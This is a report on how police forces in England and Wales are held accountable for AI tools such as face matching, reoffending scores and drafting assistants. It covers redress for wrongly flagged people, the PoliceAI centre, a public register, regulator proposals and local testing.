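A named person could prevent more errors if they had the power to stop an output before it was used. The intelligence commander in Birmingham might have caught the invented match if every report had needed the commander's approval before it was sent out. Adensamer and colleagues built a prototype questionnaire, Vera, to look for gaps between responsibility and power. It asks an organisation who carries out each task, who has to answer for each type of failure, and who has the authority to change the system or switch it off. It then flags any case where someone is responsible for a problem but cannot fix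 it. The pandemic prevented the researchers from testing Vera in real workplaces, so its value is unproven, but the questions are sensible.

The face-matching software in the Police National Database would probably fail this test, because chief constables answer for its use but cannot replace the algorithm. Naming one person in each force would make it clearer whom to blame but would not give that person more control. It could even create a moral crumple zone, especially if the force chose someone junior.

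### What the wrongly flagged person can do

Suppose police in England arrest an innocent man because of a false face match and release him nine hours later. He has three possible routes to redress, and a fourth if they charge him.

| Route | What he might get | Records he needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint to the force or the IOPC | An explanation, an apology, or disciplinary action against an officer | Who ran the search, what it returned, and who decided to act on it |
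| Judicial review | A ruling that the force's policy or decision was unlawful | The policy, the equality and data protection assessments, and the reasons recorded at the time |
| Claim for damages | Compensation | The custody record, and what the arresting officer knew |
| Exclusion of evidence | A trial without the disputed match | The original image, the other candidates, the similarity score and the version of the software |

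A complaint is free and does not require a lawyer, but the force handles most complaints itself. Judicial review is better suited to challenging a policy, and winning may bring no money, as Edward Bridges found. A claimant must act promptly, normally within three months, which is a short time for someone who may not know that software was involved.

If the man sues for false imprisonment, he has to show only that the police detained him, and the force must then justify the detention. The chief constable is liable for the officers' wrongs, so the force pays any damages rather than the individual officer. However, the arrest may have been lawful even though the man was innocent. The officer needed reasonable grounds to suspect him and to think an arrest necessary, and courts judge this on what the officer knew at the time. An officer who honestly relied on a convincing match may meet that standard,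 in which case the man gets no damages. Vagle's worry about good-faith reliance on AI is strongest here. A record showing that the match had barely passed the threshold, and that nobody had looked for other evidence, would help the man argue that the suspicion was unreasonable.

Excluding evidence helps only people who have been charged. Under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a judge can refuse to admit prosecution evidence that would make the trial too unfair. Prosecutors must also disclose material that might undermine their case, but they can't disclose a chatbot search that nobody recorded.

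The Birmingham case shows that accountability depends on records. The advisory group's meetings were recorded, so Cooke could distinguish what the police said on 16 October from what they wrote a week later. But nobody recorded the conversation with the Dutch police, and the West Midlands officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Cooke therefore could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said, although the force had treated that conversation as a turning point.

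All these routes also depend on the person knowing that something has gone wrong. A man who gets extra police visits because of a mistaken "high" rating may never learn that the rating exists.

Even a successful complaint may correct only one case. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) distinguishes the "retail bias" of one person from the "wholesale bias" of a system. In its example, a prejudiced caseworker who handles 12 cases a day affects about 3,000 people a year. If 300 caseworkers have to use a system with the same prejudice, the system affects up to 900,000 people a year. An investigator looking at a single complaint could easily blame the error on one careless officer. To spot the wider fault, a force would need to record which tool, if any, had contributed to each complaint.

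## Could someone else do the checking?

Even if a force recorded which tool had contributed to each complaint, somebody would still need to work out whether the tool was at fault. Some reformers would divide that work more clearly among the force's own staff. Others would give part of it to a national centre, or to a regulator with the power to stop the use of a tool.

### Dividing the work within a force

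In 2018 Marion Oswald, who later chaired the West Midlands ethics committee, and three co-authors published a checklist called ALGO-CARE. They developed it from their study of HART, Durham's tool for predicting reoffending. The letters stand for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable.

The ALGO-CARE checklist touches on all three kinds of check. Under "advisory", a force considers whether officers remain free to depart from the tool's result, and under "accuracy", whether anyone regularly confirms that the tool is as accurate as its makers say. But these questions are addressed to the force as a whole, so a chief constable can agree that somebody should confirm the accuracy without assigning anyone to do it.

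CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, goes further. Its *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) has separate questions for chief officers, users and oversight bodies. A force that followed it would record who is responsible for buying, running, maintaining, modifying and retiring each system, and name one person accountable for the system's function, outputs and proper use. Chief officers would need evidence that somebody had looked for bias, and enough resources to keep monitoring.

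The division is less clear for users. CENTRIC asks them whether they have the means to monitor a system's performance and whether suitable measures are in place against any remaining bias. It counts both people who rely on the outputs and people who helped to buy the system as users. An offender manager and a head of procurement therefore get the same questions, and the offender manager is unlikely to be able to answer these two.

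CENTRIC's advice on oversight is more useful. It says a force's policies should let oversight bodies demand the information they need without going to court, a principle it calls compellability. If the force can't share something for security reasons, independent assessors with the right clearance should examine it instead. This would have given the Bedfordshire panel better evidence than written confirmation that the force had done its legal checks.

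However, the guidance is for self-audit, and no law requires a force to use it. CENTRIC itself warns that accountability without a "so what?" element will be "heavily diluted".

Forces have a poor record with other voluntary schemes. Statewatch reports that William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, said his office had found "no evidence" of forces following a national model for decisions about buying technology. All 43 forces signed up in 2023 to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which Hampshire and Thames Valley used to describe their domestic abuse model. But Anna Cardoso of the campaign group Liberty recently told a London Assembly committee that adoption was very low, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Transparency 'really important' as Met Police expands use of AI* (2026).

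### What PoliceAI will test

PoliceAI, the national centre that opened in June 2026, is meant to do some of the testing for forces. In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, the policing minister, Jones, argued that most AI products rely on the same narrow set of underlying models, so it would be "pointless" for each force to check those models for accuracy and bias. PoliceAI would check them once for all forces.

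She has a strong case on staffing alone. PoliceAI has around 50 employees, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time* (2026). If each of the 43 forces hired two people to test software, they would employ 86 between them, and many would repeat each other's work. A national team can also employ specialists whom a small force could not keep busy.

The government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets out the centre's remit. An AI Lab will test and compare commercial and open-source models and adapt them for British policing. Forces will be able to try a model on data in a "sandbox" before using it in live operations. In its first year, PoliceAI is concentrating on tools that prepare case files, help with disclosure, check crime data, analyse CCTV and classify images. It will also work out what safeguards forces need for Microsoft Copilot, the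 assistant that produced the invented football match. Reoffending scores are not on the first-year list, so the offender manager in West Yorkshire may have to wait for the centre's help.

PoliceAI will take over part of the validation of AI tools, but it "will not make ethical judgements on whether an AI tool should be used" or decide what to do about individual outputs. Chief officers remain responsible for both. By the government's own account, then, PoliceAI is not the "single accountable body for the service" that Neil Basu, the former head of counter-terrorism policing, welcomed in the government's launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*.

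PoliceAI's remit also doesn't include stopping a force from using a tool. The original plan, in Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026), was to make "approved" AI tools available to every force. But a chief constable can buy a tool that PoliceAI has never seen. A chief constable who chooses an approved tool still has the equality duty, and so must consider whether PoliceAI's results cover the way the force will use the tool.

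### Can one body promote tools and test them?

The government also wants PoliceAI to get AI into use quickly. Andy Marsh, who runs the College of Policing, where PoliceAI is based, has said that the centre should evaluate tools thoroughly before spreading them "like wildfire" to forces. He is right to put evaluation first, but staff whose success depends on spreading the tools have a reason to hope that the evaluation goes well.

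The timetable is more worrying than the metaphor. Up to ten forces will pilot tools for sorting, disclosing and summarising digital evidence during 2026–27, and the launch announcement already says that all forces will get them in 2027. Jones said more cautiously that the government would "look to scale". The government also intends to free at least six million hours of police time by the end of 2028. If a pilot shows that a summarising tool leaves out important messages, PoliceAI will have to tell people who are already counting on those hours.

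Its director answers to the College's chief executive and board, who answer to the Home Secretary, and a Home Office grant agreement sets its yearly objectives. The College also writes the standards for police technology. Microsoft and Kent Police are to be partners in a Copilot "centre of excellence", so Microsoft will help advise forces on using its own product responsibly.

Some of the most likely outside critics are also partners. CENTRIC is helping to build the public register. Jones also promised to work more closely with the academic team led by Oswald and Muffy Calder, whose PROBabLE Futures project produced the count of 70 tools. Their involvement should make the tests better, but it leaves fewer experts who have no stake in them.

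The argument for central testing is convincing, because few forces would test these tools properly on their own and many would end up trusting the supplier. But it does not show that the body that tests the tools must also promote them. The government has said that models will be "independently tested for accuracy and bias", following the example of facial recognition, which the National Physical Laboratory tested. If PoliceAI pays outside laboratories to test other tools in the same way, the conflict of interest will be much smaller.

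An independent laboratory was not enough for the Police National Database, though. Police chiefs went back to the old threshold despite the laboratory's results, which stayed unpublished for more than a year. To guard against a repeat, PoliceAI could promise before each test to publish the results, and state which result would stop the rollout. It could announce, for instance, that no summarising tool will be rolled out nationally if it misses more than one in a hundred of the messages that prosecutors have marked as important. Such a commitment would not require legislation, and it would be much harder to agree on once the results were known.

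### The public register

The government promised a public register of police AI tools, with a first version by autumn 2026. It seems not to have appeared by early December, when the London Assembly committee heard that freedom of information requests did not reveal enough about how the police use AI.

Each entry is supposed to explain what a tool does, why the police use it, what risks they have identified, how they reduce those risks and what steps the force took to make sure the tool was reliable. This would be a big improvement. The PROBabLE Futures team spent a year building its map of tools because, as Police Professional reports, no single source existed.

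But readers can't learn how accurate a model is from a list of the steps taken to check it. West Midlands Police could have written truthfully that it had tested its reoffending model on recent cases and shown the results to an ethics committee. Nobody reading that would have learned that 62% of the model's flags were wrong. The register would be far more useful if each entry gave the error rates, the date of the last test and the version tested.

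Forces may also be able to leave some information out of what they disclose. The government expects the disclosure rules to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which Statewatch points out could exclude information about investigations, commercial interests or national security. The commercial exemption is the most troubling, because suppliers have already cited confidentiality when refusing to give forces information they need for their own checks.

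It is also unclear whether forces will have to take part. Jones said that all of them "will need to complete this registry", while the factsheet says only that the government "expects" it and "will act where this is not the case". Statewatch concluded that the register would not be compulsory. The Home Office could make it compulsory in practice by withholding grants from forces that refuse, but it has not said what action it would take.

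### A regulator that could refuse

In 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee proposed an independent national body to evaluate and certify police technology. According to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022), a summary by a society for technology lawyers, the body would set minimum scientific standards, which ministers would turn into regulations. No force could deploy a tool until the body had certified it, and after a transition period the rule would also apply to tools already in use. Forces could still choose what to buy, but the committee thought they had neither the resources nor the expertise to evaluate tools systematically.

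Such a body would take over much of the work of validating tools. It would also do some ethical scrutiny, because the committee wanted it to refuse certificates for any technology under a government moratorium. Officers would still check outputs, and their training would be mandatory. Inspectors would look at whether staff could really challenge a result.

The body would also have a lot of work to do. If it could evaluate 20 tools a year, it would need three and a half years to test the 70 already known, and suppliers would have updated many of them by then. It would have to concentrate on the tools that could do the most harm and decide which updates needed a new test. Certification might also make officers less careful. An officer who hears that a tool has passed a national test may trust it much as the London officers trusted their system after hearing at a briefing that it was "100% effective".

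The government of the day did not create the body, but others have taken up the idea. In *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing* (2025), the law reform organisation Justice called for an independent body to set national standards, and warned against letting 43 forces continue to experiment without transparency, technical standards and legal clarity.

Liberty's petition *Demand Limits on Police AI* lists eight demands, including mandatory independent testing before the police use any AI system on the public, continuous monitoring afterwards, a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory, and a well-resourced regulator to enforce it all. Liberty accepts that Parliament cannot pass a law for every new technology, so it wants one general framework that can adapt.

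Liberty also wants anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision to be told about it and given enough information to challenge it. At present those safeguards can cease to apply once a human is meaningfully involved. The man the software rates "high" would therefore gain a right he may not have now. The demand for a "named, accountable human" behind every decision would help him less, because his offender manager can already be named but cannot tell whether the score is reliable.

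The government has moved some way towards a regulator. In December 2025 it began consulting on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition, biometrics and similar technologies, and the Home Office has since announced an independent watchdog. Jones said in June that the Police Reform Bill would also set limits on live facial recognition. How much the watchdog can check will depend on its remit and powers. If it covered only biometrics and similar technologies, it would miss most of the known tools, including reoffending scores and drafting software. If it could only publish criticism, it would have no more power than an ethics committee, even with better funding.

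An elected overseer outside the police can sometimes stop a purchase. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, whose office does the work of a police and crime commissioner, blocked a proposed two-year deal for the American company Palantir to automate intelligence analysis in the Metropolitan Police's criminal investigations. But a mayor has no laboratory for testing such systems and is unlikely to look at every small contract.

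### How forensic science does it

England and Wales already regulate one kind of technical police work, forensic science, in roughly the way the Lords wanted. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave statutory powers to an existing regulator, whose code of practice took effect in October 2023. Before a forensic unit uses a method covered by the code, such as DNA profiling, it must show that the method is fit for purpose. This means deciding what the method has to do, setting the pass mark in advance, testing the method and recording the results. A unit that adopts a method from elsewhere can rely on the earlier validation, but it must still verify that the method works when its own staff use it.

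Each organisation must also have a "senior accountable individual", who answers for compliance with the code and managing the risks. This role improves on Liberty's version of the named person, because somebody at that level can fund a test or stop the work. If a unit's work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or the course of justice, the regulator can investigate, order the unit to put things right, and prohibit the activity in the meantime. Courts can also take a breach of the code into account.

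If the same rules applied to police AI, a senior person in each force would have a legal duty to ensure that validation took place. Neither the equality duty nor the College's guidance creates such a duty. *PROBabLE Futures hosts workshop on 'AI in Law Enforcement'*, by Paul and Lawal, describes a discussion of what AI can learn from DNA profiling, breathalysers, polygraphs and police dogs. The participants thought that ways of managing uncertain tools already existed, and that the hard part was applying them at the speed and scale of AI.

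The comparison works best for face matching, transcription and translation. A tester can use recordings and faces for which the right answer is known, just as a laboratory tests a DNA method on samples from known people. The comparison works much less well for predictions, because nobody has a sample of people who are certain to reoffend in the next two years, and police action changes what happens to the people the tool flags.

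Forensic results are also usually meant for court, where a defence expert can challenge them, but a reoffending score may lead only to a home visit that no judge hears about. A regulator might have no reason to examine that score if its powers were modelled on those used to regulate forensic science, which protect investigations and trials. Software also changes faster than most laboratory methods, and a supplier can update a tool overnight without the force noticing.

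Forensic regulation leaves ethical scrutiny to others. The regulator can make sure that a laboratory profiles DNA correctly, but Parliament decided whose DNA the police may keep. Creating a legal duty also does not provide the staff to carry it out. Even before the code became statutory, many forces struggled for years to get their digital forensics units accredited.

### Why an approved tool still needs local tests

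Jones's remark that separate checks are pointless was about the underlying model, which may be identical in 20 products. It doesn't contradict the College of Policing, which tells forces always to retest a bought tool on their own operational data, because the College means the finished tool, running with one force's records, settings and staff.

The difference is easiest to see with a risk score. Suppose a central laboratory finds that a tool correctly identifies 75% of people who become high harm and 93% of those who don't, the same rates as the West Midlands model in use. Three forces buy the tool, and they differ only in how common high-harm offenders are among the people they score.

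| High-harm offenders among those scored | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% |
| 5.4% | 38% |
| 10% | 54% |

All three forces would have the same certificate, but more than four in five flags would be wrong in the first force and slightly fewer than half in the third. The rates of 75% and 93% would probably vary too, because forces keep different records. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, warns that police AI is only as good as its data and that datasets differ between forces. For example, a model developed with prison records may do worse in a force that has none.

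Language tools also have local problems. A laboratory might test transcription on clear recordings from an interview room, while a force uses it on body camera footage from outside a nightclub, where many speakers have accents that were rare in the test. Ogbonna and colleagues therefore define evaluation to include how well a model works within policing workflows. For example, a draft statement is safer when an officer has ten minutes to correct it than when she has two.

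Breathalysers show how central and local checks can be combined. The Home Secretary approves the type of machine that police stations use to produce evidence, so no force has to establish for itself that breath analysis works. But the machine still runs a check against a known standard before and after each suspect's breath samples. EU law divides the checking of AI in a similar way, with the provider testing a system and the deployer monitoring it in use.

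A force could test a drafting tool locally without much work. Suppose PoliceAI finds serious errors in 2% of the statements that a tool drafts in the laboratory. The force then compares 150 of its own drafts with the recordings, having decided in advance to stop using the tool if it finds seven or more serious errors. If the local error rate is also 2%, the force should find about three errors and has a 3% chance of stopping by mistake. If the local rate is really 6%, it should find about nine and has roughly a four in five chance of reaching the threshold. At 45 minutes a statement, the check would take one person about three weeks. Even a small force could manage that, especially if PoliceAI supplied the method and the marking scheme.

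Testing a reoffending score requires data on thousands of people and two years of outcomes. A force could save time by running the tool on old records, and PoliceAI could write the analysis code. The smallest forces might still have too few cases to compare ethnic groups. They could pool their results with similar neighbouring forces, which would hide some local differences but be much better than not testing.

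Two approved tools can also be unreliable when used together, because neither certificate would cover the mistakes one passes to the other. And no national test can cover a use that headquarters doesn't know about, such as the Copilot searches in Birmingham.

### What reformers want next

In 2022, Zilka and colleagues proposed fairly modest changes: more engagement with the people who have a stake in these tools, and better documentation. A force should write down what a tool is for, how it will achieve this compared with other options, and how staff will monitor it. None of this requires a regulator. The documentation would give any later tester a purpose to test the tool against, but the proposals leave open who would do the testing.

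Lawal and colleagues ended their 2026 report for PROBabLE Futures with 26 recommendations for the Home Office, PoliceAI, the College, prosecutors, judges, suppliers and researchers. According to Northumbria University, the team wants other AI tools to be independently evaluated at national level, as facial recognition already is. It also wants compulsory transparency with public registers, tougher rules for buying and testing tools, better training, and research into what happens when forces link several AI systems. PoliceAI and its register could meet some of these recommendations if the evaluation is independent and the register is mandatory.

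Money may limit all of these plans. At the PROBabLE Futures workshop, one panellist estimated that the police spend about £2 billion on technology, roughly 97% of it on legacy systems. If that is right, only about £60 million is left for everything new, including the tests.

On 25 November 2026, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into technology in policing. *New inquiry* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) invites evidence on how the government should balance national direction with local flexibility, and what governance would keep police technology proportionate and maintain public confidence. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, also wants to know the risks of a more centralised strategy. The committee has reason to ask, because an attempt to modernise the Police National Database was abandoned after failing to meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality.

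None of the published questions is directly about who should test a tool before the police use it, or who should be able to stop the police from using an untested one. But the question on governance is broad enough to include both, and the committee is accepting written evidence until 3 February 2027.
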